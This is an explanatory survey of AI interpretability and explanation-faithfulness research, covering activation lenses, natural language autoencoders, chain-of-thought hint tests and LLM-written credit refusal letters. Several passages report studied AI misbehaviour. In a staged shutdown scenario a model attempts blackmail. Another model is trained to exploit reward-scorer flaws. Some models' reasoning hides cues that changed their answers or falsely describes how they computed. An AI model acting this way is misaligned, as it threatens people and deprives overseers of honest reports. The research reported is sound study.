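Across 50 prompts that needed such an intermediate step, swapping the intermediate concept produced the expected new answer 70 per cent of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5. These swaps took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the network than swaps of the answer itself. This suggests that the model used the animal to work out the number, and that the swaps did not work just because the "ant" direction already included some of "6".

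A further experiment tested whether the effect depended on these words or whether any representation of a concept would produce it. The researchers estimated the directions for intermediate concepts without using the lens, then split each into a part that a few lens words could express and a remainder. The expressible part typically contained 10 to 15 per cent of the variation. Swapping it changed the answer as expected on 61 per cent of 90 prompts, while swapping the remainder did so on 28 per cent. When the researchers also stopped the remainder from re-creating the words in later layers, its success rate fell to 6 per cent.

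### A correct word that the model isn't using

The lens can also list a correct word that the model doesn't use for the task. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model passages in various languages and replaced one language's component with another's, for example Spanish with French. When asked which language the Spanish passage was in, the model answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The word "Spanish" had appeared in the lens at similar rates in all these tasks, so without the swaps, a reader might have assumed that the model needed the word each time.

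Other tasks showed the same division. After the researchers removed the ten strongest lens directions at each token, the model could still judge the sentiment of a text and extract answers from it. But its accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero under the strongest version of this treatment. The lens therefore seems to reveal more about flexible reasoning than about routine processing.

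In one staged test, an AI assistant with access to a company's email learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down. Sonnet 4.5 attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. The lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt. When the researchers removed the directions for these and related words, the model described the scenario as a test in its written reasoning in 3 per cent of runs, down from 71 per cent, and attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180 runs. In most runs it still refused on ethical grounds. But recognising the test had contributed to its good behaviour, so an explanation based on ethics alone would have been incomplete.

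The paper describes several limits of the tool. The basic lens can only list single tokens, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the three are related. In roughly the first third of the network the lists are mostly noise, and some later lists make no sense to the researchers either. The part of the state that the lens words capture never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variation in activations. The lens might also miss a harmful habit that had become routine.

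The title refers to a neuroscientific theory in which a small "workspace" makes selected information available to the whole brain. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, commented on the comparison after several exchanges with one of the researchers, who revised the work partly in response. *J-Space*, an explainer that reproduces a small example on an open model, concludes that the findings show neither the presence nor the absence of subjective experience. The lens's usefulness as an explanation doesn't depend on that question, but most of the evidence for its usefulness comes from Anthropic's tests on its own models.

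### Turning activations into sentences

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) says that sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs "don't speak for themselves", because a trained researcher has to interpret their results. Several groups have therefore trained language models to describe activations in sentences. Activation oracles, for example, receive only the activations and answer questions such as "What language is this text in?" Training them requires activations whose correct descriptions are already known, which limits what they can learn.

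Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed most of this requirement. Their method uses two copies of the language model under study. One, the verbalizer, receives an activation h in place of a word and writes a short description. The other, the reconstructor, reads the description and tries to recover h. Training minimises the average of

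|h − reconstruction from the description|²

The quality measure is the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstruction is no better than the average activation and 1 if it is perfect. The finished systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

This objective doesn't require the description to be readable or true. Two copies of a model could in principle develop a private code, and in some early runs the text did turn into gibberish while the reconstructions improved. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both copies on summaries by another Claude model, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be processing at that point in a text. This gave the descriptions a plausible style before the main training began, so their fluency is no evidence that they are faithful.

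### How the researchers checked the sentences

To check whether the descriptions hid information in a private code, the researchers paraphrased them, shuffled their points or translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the useful information was in the ordinary meaning of the text.

They also edited descriptions to see the effect on the model. For the rabbit couplet, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description and changed related words to match. The reconstructor turned the original and edited text into activations, and the researchers added the difference to the model's state at the end of the first line. When the addition was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The intervention succeeded only about half the time, and some resulting lines were odd.

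A second edit is more convincing because it did not mention the desired output. Claude Opus 4.6 was supposed to give a random odd number, but a note in its instructions indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model usually gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers more common. But the original behaviour was sensitive to small details, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the public version of the model.

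Outside evidence supported some descriptions too. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions repeatedly mentioned a Russian-speaking user, long before the model produced any Russian. This led the researchers to look for and find faulty training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the reply had not.

The researchers could not check directly whether the model recognised that it was being tested, so they varied the conditions. The descriptions mentioned tests more often in evaluations than in ordinary use, and less often after the researchers made the prompts more realistic, although some of those differences were within the noise. On 10 of 16 evaluations, the descriptions mentioned a test in more than 5 per cent of transcripts, and on 7 of those 10 the model never wrote that it suspected one. But in the blackmail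 scenario, the descriptions mentioned a test less often than the model openly called the scenario a test. The researchers had sampled only 50 tokens from each long response, and even the descriptions of tokens next to the model's open statements often did not mention a test.

Finally, they set automated investigators to work on a model that Anthropic had trained to exploit supposed flaws in the program that scored its answers, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes. Investigators with the new tool could find the underlying cause without access to the training data. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help in any version of the task. They had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea that connected the separate habits. But when investigators could search only the early training documents, searching alone worked well and the descriptions did not improve the results.

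### Descriptions that are partly false

The descriptions contain many false statements, at a rate that stayed about the same throughout training. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. General statements about the theme were right more often than specific ones, and statements that recurred over several neighbouring tokens were more reliable than those that appeared once. On average, removing a true statement harmed the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but this effect is an unreliable test of whether any single statement is true.

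Readers can easily catch false statements about the text by rereading it, but a false statement about the model's internal processing may look just as convincing and be much harder to check. Because the verbalizer is a large language model, it could infer something plausible that the activation doesn't contain. A linear probe is far less able to do this.

The method also requires a lot of computation. For the model Gemma-3-27B, the main training took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. Describing each activation then takes about 500 tokens, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token in a text longer than about ten thousand tokens. They recommend using the descriptions to form hypotheses and other methods to confirm them.

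### How much the labels cover

All these methods put some of a network's processing into human terms, but each leaves part of it out.

| Method | What a person reads | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution graph | Labelled groups of learned features, joined by arrows | Error nodes, the reasons for the attention patterns, and the parts removed to make the graph readable |
| Jacobian lens | A ranked list of words | At least 90 per cent of the variation in activations, and the relations between the words |
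| Natural language autoencoder | A few short paragraphs | 20 to 40 per cent of the variation, and any indication of which sentences are true |

The percentages do not measure how much of the reason for an answer each method captures. In the experiments with the lens, a small part of a concept's representation had most of the effect on the answer. Conversely, a description could reconstruct 80 per cent of an activation by covering the topic and style of a text, but omit the one detail that decided the output.

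The labels are also translations of learned features into human terms. "Texas" is a good name for a group of features if replacing it with the "California" group changes the model's answer from Austin to Sacramento, but the name doesn't show that the model represents Texas the way a person does. A network may use combinations of features that no language has a word for, and a method that can only produce words will miss them or give them misleading names.

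The most defensible explanation from inside a network is therefore narrow, such as "this model represented Texas on the way to Austin, and changing that representation changed the answer". If a lender used a language model to assess applicants' letters and the lens listed "debt" while the model processed one, the lender could test a similar explanation by removing that direction and seeing whether the recommendation changed. This test would provide much better evidence than the word alone, but the lender would still not know what else had contributed.

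## Reasons that language models give in words

A lender that uses a language model to assess applicants' letters can ask the model for its reasons and get an answer in plain English, which it can't do with a boosted model. But a plausible answer may be wrong. The imaginary refusal letter about debt also sounded sensible and fit the case, yet it led a borrower to fix the wrong problem.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research into the workings of neural networks, traces the idea of programs that explain themselves back to MYCIN, a medical expert system of the 1970s. When asked about its advice, MYCIN could display the rules it had applied. A language model has no such rules to display. It produces an explanation one token at a time, like any other text, and nothing in that process guarantees that the explanation describes the computation behind an earlier answer.

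### Before the answer and after it

Many models write out steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Each new token depends on the text so far, so these steps can help produce the answer. A model may instead explain its answer afterwards, when a user asks why. Because the answer is already in the text, the model can write a sensible justification from the question and answer alone, and so could a different model given the same text.

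Reasoning steps written before the answer don't always contribute to it either. A researcher can test this by inserting a mistake into the steps and letting the model continue. If the mistake carries through to the answer, the answer depended on the steps, but if the answer stays the same, it may not have. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) uses this test and concludes that the role of the written steps varies with the difficulty of the task. That makes sense, because a model can sometimes answer an easy question without them.

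### How a model added 36 and 59

A clear example of a false self-explanation comes from Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025). Researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the sum of 36 and 59, and it correctly answered 95. Its attribution graph showed two calculations running in parallel. One estimated the sum at roughly 92. The other added only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. Together, these results give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

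The researchers then asked the model how it got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. This schoolbook method gives 95, but the graph shows a different method. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of adding numbers without written steps.

An attribution graph leaves out much of the computation, so it can't prove that the model did no carrying. But the explanation could be fluent, relevant and arithmetically correct without describing how the model got its answer. If the model had written out the carrying before answering, those steps might have produced the 95.

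### Planting a hint

Researchers can also test written reasoning without looking inside the model. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with an added cue that points to an option it didn't choose, such as a sentence reporting that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If the model switches to C, they conclude that the cue influenced the answer and check whether the written reasoning mentions the professor. They then calculate the share of influenced answers whose reasoning mentions the cue.

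Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), their cues, such as answers suggested by a supposed expert, regularly changed models' answers without appearing in the reasoning. Those models are several generations old, and developers have since trained "reasoning models" specifically to write long chains of thought.

Anthropic tested two reasoning models in 2025 with six types of hint. In cases where a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39 per cent of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so a lack of space doesn't seem to explain the omissions.

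Anthropic traced one such case inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and the prompt included the user's own answer of 4. The model could not calculate the cosine directly. It wrote that the cosine was about 0.8 and multiplied this by 5 to get 4, but the attribution graph showed that it had got 0.8 by dividing the user's answer by 5.

### Twelve models in 2026

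Young repeated the hint test on 12 models with public weights, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 70 per cent of them. This rate varied with the type of hint and ranged from 40 to 90 per cent across models, with no clear relationship to model size.

| What the prompt contained | Share of influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledged it |
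|---|---|
| A claim that the model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 36% |
| A professor's opinion | 54% |
| The answer in data tags attached to the question | 70% |
| The answer that an automatic grader supposedly expects | 78% |
| The answer from a supposedly stolen answer key | 79% |

The example of the professor may be the most relevant to a lender, because a loan officer's opinion in a file could influence a model in much the same way.

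DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 75 per cent of the time in this study, almost twice Anthropic's figure. The increase is not good evidence that the model had improved, because Young used blunter hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement, and may have tested a different version of the model. The results also depend on how acknowledgement is judged. Young used another language model to decide whether each chain of thought acknowledged the hint, and compared it with a second method that began with a keyword search. Qwen3.5-27B's acknowledgement rate was 68 per cent by the first method and 99 per cent by the second. Percentages from hint experiments are therefore hard to interpret without knowing which hints and which judge were used.

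The gap between the reasoning and the final answer is harder to dismiss. In a rough count of keywords, about 87 per cent of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, compared with 29 per cent of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement, but they may have left it out because the prompt asked them only to select an option. Either way, a person who sees only the final answer usually won't learn about the hint.

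Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for it in ordinary questions. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions, with a different argument for each. For example, it might answer yes both when asked whether river A is longer than river B and when asked whether B is longer than A. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was less monitorable, meaning less useful for detecting misbehaviour, than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

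### Is an incomplete reason a false one?

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object that the hint test does not distinguish unfaithful reasoning from incomplete reasoning. Any short account of a large computation has to leave things out, and a chain of thought that omits the hint may still describe other steps accurately.

One study reproduced the usual result on three small models. When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning omitted the hint at least 80 per cent of the time. The researchers then replaced each of these supposedly unfaithful chains of thought with three dots. In many settings, the answer changed in more than 20 per cent of cases, and in one setting it changed in 60 per cent. Where the answer changed, the reasoning had contributed to the original answer even though it omitted the hint.

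Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many chains of thought for each question and calculated how often at least one of them mentioned the hint. When the hint was the professor's opinion, Gemma 3 4B reached almost 90 per cent within 16 attempts. They see this as evidence that the model had left the hint out on other attempts. But if every attempt had a 13 per cent chance of mentioning the hint, 16 attempts would also give 89 per cent. A loan applicant gets only one letter from the lender, so the rate for one attempt matters more to them.

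Their best evidence comes from separating two ways a hint can affect an answer. To measure the direct effect, they added the hint but kept the chain of thought that the model had written without it. To measure the indirect effect, which passes through the chain of thought, they removed the hint but kept the chain of thought that the model had written with it. With the professor's opinion as the hint, the indirect effect raised the probability of the suggested answer for every small model and dataset, although the text never mentioned the professor.

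This refutes the claim that such reasoning is always an afterthought. But reasoning that helps produce an answer can still be a poor explanation, because it can do so without showing why the model reasoned that way. Suppose a loan officer's note leads a model to write at length about an applicant's debts, and what it writes then leads it to recommend refusal. The reasoning about debts contributed to the recommendation, but the applicant would also want to know about the note, because without it the model would have recommended approval.

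### Predicting a model from its explanations

An incomplete explanation may still help people anticipate what a model will do. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, using data such as medical and employment records. For example, they described a patient to a model and asked whether the patient had heart disease and why. Five other language models then predicted its answer for a second patient who differed in at most two features, first without the explanation and then with it.

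The researchers measured the gain as a share of the possible improvement:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise the accuracy of the predictions from 70 to 79 per cent, they add 9 of a possible 30 percentage points, a gain of 30 per cent. Across 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, the gain ranged from 11 to 37 per cent, so the explanations contained information about the models' behaviour.

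However, between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight ahead and kill four men instead of swerving and killing four women. It explained that it would not intervene when the numbers were equal. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve. A reader who believed its explanation would have predicted that it would let the car continue straight ahead again.

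### Do models have privileged access to themselves?

A model's own explanations helped the predictors more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. Mayne and colleagues take this as a sign of privileged access, meaning that a model can draw on information about itself that an outside observer lacks. A more modest interpretation is that the same associations shape a model's judgements and its explanations. For example, a model that associates age with heart disease may use age in its judgement and also mention it in its explanation, without observing its own calculation. Its explanations would then be a good guide to how it usually judges cases, but would be less reliable for the exceptions.

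*Understanding AI from the Inside* reports less favourable evidence from Song and colleagues, who tested whether models could predict their own temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its next token. Models predicted their own temperature no better than that of other models, so general knowledge of how language models behave would be enough to make these predictions.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, asked whether training could help. They started with learned features of Llama-3.1-8B that other tools had already labelled. For each feature, they replaced a word in the input to a copy of the model with the feature's direction, and trained the copy to produce the label. They trained other models to do the same and tested all of them on new features. A language model scored how well the models' descriptions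 matched the existing labels.

| Model that wrote the descriptions | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B without training | 40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B after training | 76 |
| Llama-3-8B, a close relative, after training | 77 |
| Qwen3-8B, from another family, after training | 70 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, a much larger model, after training | 64 to 74 |

Training clearly helped, and the model described its own features better than a larger model did. But a closely related model described them just as well, so the advantage seems to come from similar internal representations, which isn't quite the same as self-knowledge. The larger model reached 74 only after the researchers trained a conversion between the two models' activations. Li and colleagues also gave each model the activation to describe, whereas a model explaining a loan decision in conversation has to find the relevant activity itself.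 A model that learns to reproduce the existing labels will also learn their errors.

In another task, closer to what a lender needs, they trained models to predict whether an answer would change if part of the prompt, such as a hint, were removed. They again found that models had an advantage in predicting their own behaviour. For a single decision, though, the lender could delete that part of the prompt and run the model again.

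### People misreport their reasons too

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. Shoppers picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it had affected their choice when the experimenters suggested it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour using general beliefs about what causes such behaviour, not by observing their own mental processes. Psychologists call a sincere but false account of this kind confabulation.

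Much as in the hint experiments, an irrelevant factor changes the choice, and the explanation cites a respectable reason instead. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), Zerilli and colleagues argued that critics hold machines to an unrealistically high standard, partly because they overestimate how transparent people are.

That is a good reply to anyone who prefers a loan officer to a model only because the officer can give reasons, but it is a weaker excuse for relying on the reasons a model gives. A researcher can run a model on the same letter a thousand times with one sentence changed, while a loan officer would remember the first version. Stronger evidence about the model is therefore easy to get, and it is reasonable to ask for it. A lender may also use one model for all its applicants, so a false reason that the model tends to give could reach thousands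 of them, whereas different officers would make different mistakes.

### Language models as narrators for other models

A lender can also keep its boosted model and use a language model only to write the letters. The lender computes an applicant's Shapley values, gives them to the language model with her record, and asks for a paragraph. This avoids part of the problem with self-explanations, because the lender can check the text against those values.

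Compared with the average applicant, the refused applicant had TreeSHAP values of 1.01 for her missed payment and 0.90 for her high utilisation. The narrator could add a claim that the missed payment shows she is careless with money, although the credit model contains nothing about her character. It could leave out her utilisation, the one thing she could change to get the loan. It could also get a direction wrong. In Sudjianto and Burakov's simulated records, a long credit history counted against one applicant, but a narrator might present it as a strength because it usually is one. Even a letter that matches the numbers perfectly shares their weaknesses, such as TreeSHAP's dependence on how the trees are arranged.

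In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (November 2026), Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens measured how often such letters were wrong and whether the errors affected some social groups more than others. They used public data on German borrowers, Saudi employees, Portuguese students and American law students. For each dataset they trained a random forest, which averages many trees instead of adding corrections, and computed Shapley values with TreeSHAP. The forests did not use characteristics such as sex, age or race. The researchers then selected 100 people from each dataset who had received an unfavourable prediction.

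Five language models wrote a letter to each person. The prompt contained the person's record, typical values for people with favourable predictions, and the three features with the largest Shapley values. Another language model extracted the claims from each letter so that the researchers could compare them with the prompt. In a manual check of 100 extractions, 94 had no errors.

| Narrator | Correct feature values | Correct direction of effect | Correct order of importance |
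|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |

In 86 per cent of the errors of direction, a model presented something in the person's favour as a reason for the refusal. Van den Bulck and colleagues call these statements plausible falsehoods. In a third of the student cases, all three listed features pointed towards passing, so none of them explained the bad prediction. Two of the models sometimes invented an explanation, such as past difficulties for students who had never failed a class.

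### Different letters for different groups

To find out why letters differed between groups, the researchers used three versions of the prompt. One included the person's sex, age, race or health, another left these out, and the third changed one of them. All three stated that the predictive model had not used these characteristics. Changing only the stated sex shows the effect of the label itself, and any difference between the sexes that remains when the prompt omits sex must come from other features.

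After correction for the number of comparisons, 19 differences in accuracy were significant, none of them in letters by Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-4.1. These differences came mainly from other features. In the Saudi data, having one to five years of work experience always counted in an employee's favour. GPT-4o mini reversed this in 37 of 39 letters, apparently because it treated longer experience as a sign of commitment. Since 53 per cent of women and 26 per cent of men had one to five years of experience, this mistake would affect women more even if the model treated both sexes the same. The letters gave the correct direction for the most important feature to only 37 per cent of women, compared with 70 per cent of men.

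The 34 differences in what the letters mentioned came mainly from the labels, and half of them occurred in letters by Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the two most accurate narrators. In the law school data, 38 per cent of its letters to non-white applicants included a statement that race and gender had played no part in the decision, compared with 12 per cent of its letters to white applicants. When the researchers relabelled the non-white applicants as white, the rate fell to 10 per cent. These disclaimers were true, but they took up space in letters limited to 250 words. Letters to non-white applicants covered 15 per cent of the features outside the main three when the prompt gave the applicant's race, and 28 per cent when it did not.

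Six differences concerned tone. GPT-4.1 wrote slightly less positive letters to boys than to girls, averaging 0.37 and 0.44 on a scale from −1 to 1, and the gap disappeared when the prompt left out their sex. The scores are based on counting words from a list that researchers developed for product reviews, so they are weaker evidence than the errors of fact.

Leaving out the characteristics removed most of the differences in coverage and tone, but not the errors about features such as work experience. Only the two most accurate models showed no significant differences between groups, and only when the characteristics were left out. The study used 100 people per dataset and one prompt template, so it could have missed smaller differences. These two models also run on outside companies' computers, so a lender that used them would have to send its customers' records to those companies. A small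 model that the lender could run itself would protect customers' privacy better, but the small models in this study made far more errors.

To give a short list of reasons, the lender may not need a language model. It could write one sentence for each feature and direction, have someone check them, and let an ordinary program pick the sentences that match the largest Shapley values. The letters would be duller, but they would include a claim that an applicant is careless with money only if someone at the lender had written and approved it.

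## Testing whether an explanation is true of the model

Van den Bulck and colleagues could check the narrators' letters against the Shapley values the letters reported. Nobody has such an answer key for the Shapley values themselves. A lender can read every split in its boosted model but won't find a list of true reasons to compare an explanation with. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* that people who need post-hoc explanations usually have no such list.

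Researchers therefore test explanations indirectly. They work out what an explanation implies about the model, change the input or the model itself, and check whether the results fit.

### Changing the input

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, analyse eight tests that work by changing the input. One of them, infidelity, is for explanations that give each feature a share. The tester reads the shares as a forecast of how far the model's score will fall when features change:

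infidelity = average over I of ( Σ φᵢIᵢ − [s(x) − s(x − I)] )²

Here x is the case being explained, s is the model's score, φᵢ is feature i's share, and I is the change subtracted from the input. For a yes-or-no feature, Iᵢ is 1 if the tester removes the problem and 0 if not. A lower result is better.

The refused applicant has Shapley values of 1.4 for her missed payment and 1.3 for her high utilisation, measured against someone with neither problem. Another explanation could instead give the effect of removing each problem alone, which is 1.2 for the missed payment and 1.1 for the high utilisation.

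| What the tester removes | Actual fall in log-odds | Forecast from Shapley values | Forecast from single effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payment | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| High utilisation | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Both | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.3 |

Which explanation has the lower infidelity depends on which changes the tester tries. If the tester removes one problem at a time, the Shapley values have an infidelity of 0.04 and the single effects have 0, the best possible score. Removing both problems together gives the Shapley values 0 and the single effects 0.16.

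Two other tests suit explanations that only name a set of features, R. DeYoung and colleagues proposed them in 2020 for models that classify text, where R is a set of words:

sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R kept)

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x with R removed)

If the named features are enough to support the prediction, removing all the others hardly lowers the score, so a low sufficiency value is good. Removing the named features themselves lowers the score a lot if the prediction depends on them, so a high comprehensiveness value is good.

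These tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Suppose a model adds 3 to the log-odds if utilisation was high at the start or the end of the month, or both, and 1 for a missed payment. For an applicant with all three problems, the model adds 4.

| The explanation names | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|
| High utilisation at the start of the month | 4 − 3 = 1 | 4 − 4 = 0 |
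| Missed payment | 4 − 1 = 3 | 4 − 3 = 1 |

The explanation based on utilisation scores higher on sufficiency, and the one based on the missed payment scores higher on comprehensiveness. Both results are correct. High utilisation at the start of the month is enough to produce most of the increase, but correcting that entry alone would not help her, because the end-of-month figure triggers the same penalty.

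Shanklin and his co-authors construct a four-feature model and three explanations of one of its outputs. Infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness each rank a different explanation first. Adding a feature never lowers the model's score, so the conflict doesn't come from strange behavior in the model. They also cite *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, a 2023 comparison on tabular data, as evidence that an explanation may pass one test and fail another.

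### Records that could not exist

All these tests remove features, which, like shuffling a column, can create a record that no real applicant could have. Deleting three words from a sentence likewise leaves text unlike anything in the training data. The model's score may fall because the input is odd and not because the feature mattered, so an explanation can do well on these tests by naming the features whose removal makes the input oddest.

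In 2019 Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy called Remove and Retrain, or ROAR. The tester removes the features that an explanation ranks highest, trains a new model on the reduced data, and measures

loss from removal = error of the retrained model − error of the original

The new model was trained on incomplete records, so they no longer differ from its training data. If the explanation identified important features, the error should rise.

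In the credit model, on the earlier assumption that applicants default at the predicted rates, shuffling missed payments raises the mean squared error by about 0.017. Retraining without them raises it by only 0.008, because the new model gets some of the lost information from utilisation. ROAR therefore measures whether other features in the data can replace the missing information, but the applicant wants to know what the original model did. As with shuffling, a near-duplicate column can hide the loss, even if the original model never used the duplicate. Krishna and colleagues add that people who need explanations often can't access the model, let alone retrain it.

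### Planting the answer

Researchers can also create the missing answer key by building a model with a known flaw. They put a false clue into the training data, confirm that the model has learned it by switching the clue on and off, and then count how much of it an explanation finds. If K is the set of k features that carry the clue, a simple score is

recovery = (number of features in K among the explanation's top k) / k

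The wolves on snow and the swapped operating rooms were tests of this sort. Randomising a network's weights, as in the sanity checks for saliency maps, is a related way to create a model with a property known in advance.

Planting a known flaw in a model gives the clearest result of any of these tests, but the result applies only to that model. Researchers usually plant a simple, strong flaw, such as by training the model on photos in which every wolf has snow behind it. A method that finds this flaw may still miss a weak dependence on postcode that appears only in combination with income. A failure is more informative, because a method that can't find an obvious flaw is unlikely to find a subtle one.

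### How often methods disagree

The lack of a decisive test would matter less if attribution methods usually agreed. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies who used these methods at work. Twenty-two almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. They minded when the methods differed on the top features, their order or their direction, but hardly anyone minded different numbers, since the methods use different scales. One data scientist had seen one method identify a bankruptcy as a reason for a loan denial and another identify it as a reason against, and said that the prediction could be trusted only with the first explanation. The data scientist was judging the explanations by their plausibility, but if the model had learned to treat bankruptcy as a good sign, the second explanation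 would have been the accurate one.

The researchers turned these complaints into measures. The simplest is

feature agreement = (number of features in both top-k lists) / k

Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both lists. Suppose one method lists utilisation, missed payments and income, and another lists missed payments, utilisation and file age. Their feature agreement is 2/3 and their rank agreement is 0.

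They compared six methods, including LIME, integrated gradients and KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by sampling. For a neural network trained on COMPAS records with seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods produced negative rank correlations for some defendants, meaning that the two methods tended to rank the features in opposite orders. Feature agreement looked somewhat better, but the researchers compared the top five of seven features, and any two such lists must share at least three. The methods generally disagreed more on German credit data, which has 20 features. For a network that classified news, most pairs had a rank agreement below 0.1.

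Agreement between methods also depended on the unit of explanation. LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 on photographs divided into patches. Integrated gradients and a method that averages gradients over noisy copies of the picture had a correlation of 0.001 on single pixels.

Krishna and colleagues suggest that complex models may lead different methods to explanations that are false in different ways. But two methods can also disagree when both are right. A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change in the input, while a Shapley value describes a comparison with a reference, so they can rank different features first.

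### How practitioners chose

The researchers then showed pairs of explanations for COMPAS predictions to about 25 people, roughly half from universities and half from companies. Participants said how much the explanations in each pair agreed and which one they would rely on. They judged that 68 per cent of the pairs mostly or completely disagreed. This figure is weak evidence of how often explanations disagree in ordinary work, because the researchers had picked pairs with various levels of agreement.

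When KernelSHAP was one of the methods that disagreed, participants chose it 66.7 per cent of the time. In 86 per cent of responses, they either used what the researchers call an arbitrary heuristic, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide. They had bar charts, descriptions of the methods and links to papers, but could not run the network on a changed record. They therefore could not have done much better, and the result is mainly a warning about teams that work from charts alone.

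### Rankings after retraining

Explanations can also change when a lender retrains the model, even if the explanation method stays the same. In *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, Lin and Wang (2025) trained 100 XGBoost models on records of 30,000 credit card accounts in Taiwan, varying only the random seed, the number that initializes the random choices made in training. The models predicted default about equally well, with AUCs between 0.774 and 0.781. For each model, Lin and Wang summed each feature's absolute Shapley values over all cases and ranked the 79 features by these totals.

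They measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's W:

W = 12S / [m²(n³ − n)]

Here m is the number of rankings and n is the number of features. To get S, they added up each feature's ranks, squared the difference between each total and the average total, and summed the squares. W is 1 if all the rankings are identical and close to 0 if they are unrelated. In this test, W was 0.9775.

Despite that figure, the middle of the ranking varied a good deal. The credit limit ranked first in 96 models and second in the other four, but an indicator for the use of revolving credit in August 2005 took 25 different ranks, from 15th to 61st. Even third place varied, going to the latest bill in 56 models and the latest payment in 29, so a lender that published its three most important features could change the list just by retraining the model.

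A feature can consistently rank last just because it is rare. An eight-month payment delay in April 2005 came last in all 100 models, but only two of the 30,000 accounts had one, so its total would be tiny whatever its effect on them. Lin and Wang studied one dataset and only global rankings, so their result doesn't show how often an individual refusal letter would change.

Stability is also different from faithfulness. Two retrained models may rely on different features, and a faithful method should then rank the features differently for each model. A program that named income in every letter would be perfectly stable, but it would be unfaithful whenever the model's decision didn't depend on income.

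### What attributions cannot reveal

A stable attribution may still fail to answer a reader's question. Bilodeau, Jaques, Koh and Kim show this with their random-guessing result in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. They ask how the output changes when one feature moves slightly from its present value, for example whether slightly lowering an applicant's utilisation would raise or lower her estimate.

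The theorem covers attributions that are complete and linear, such as Shapley values and integrated gradients. Complete means that the shares add up to the whole gap from the reference. Linear here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the share that its own function would give it. The theorem also requires some reference cases to lie outside the small range in question. For any behaviour within that range, the class of possible models must include models that behave that way there and continue in straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this last condition.

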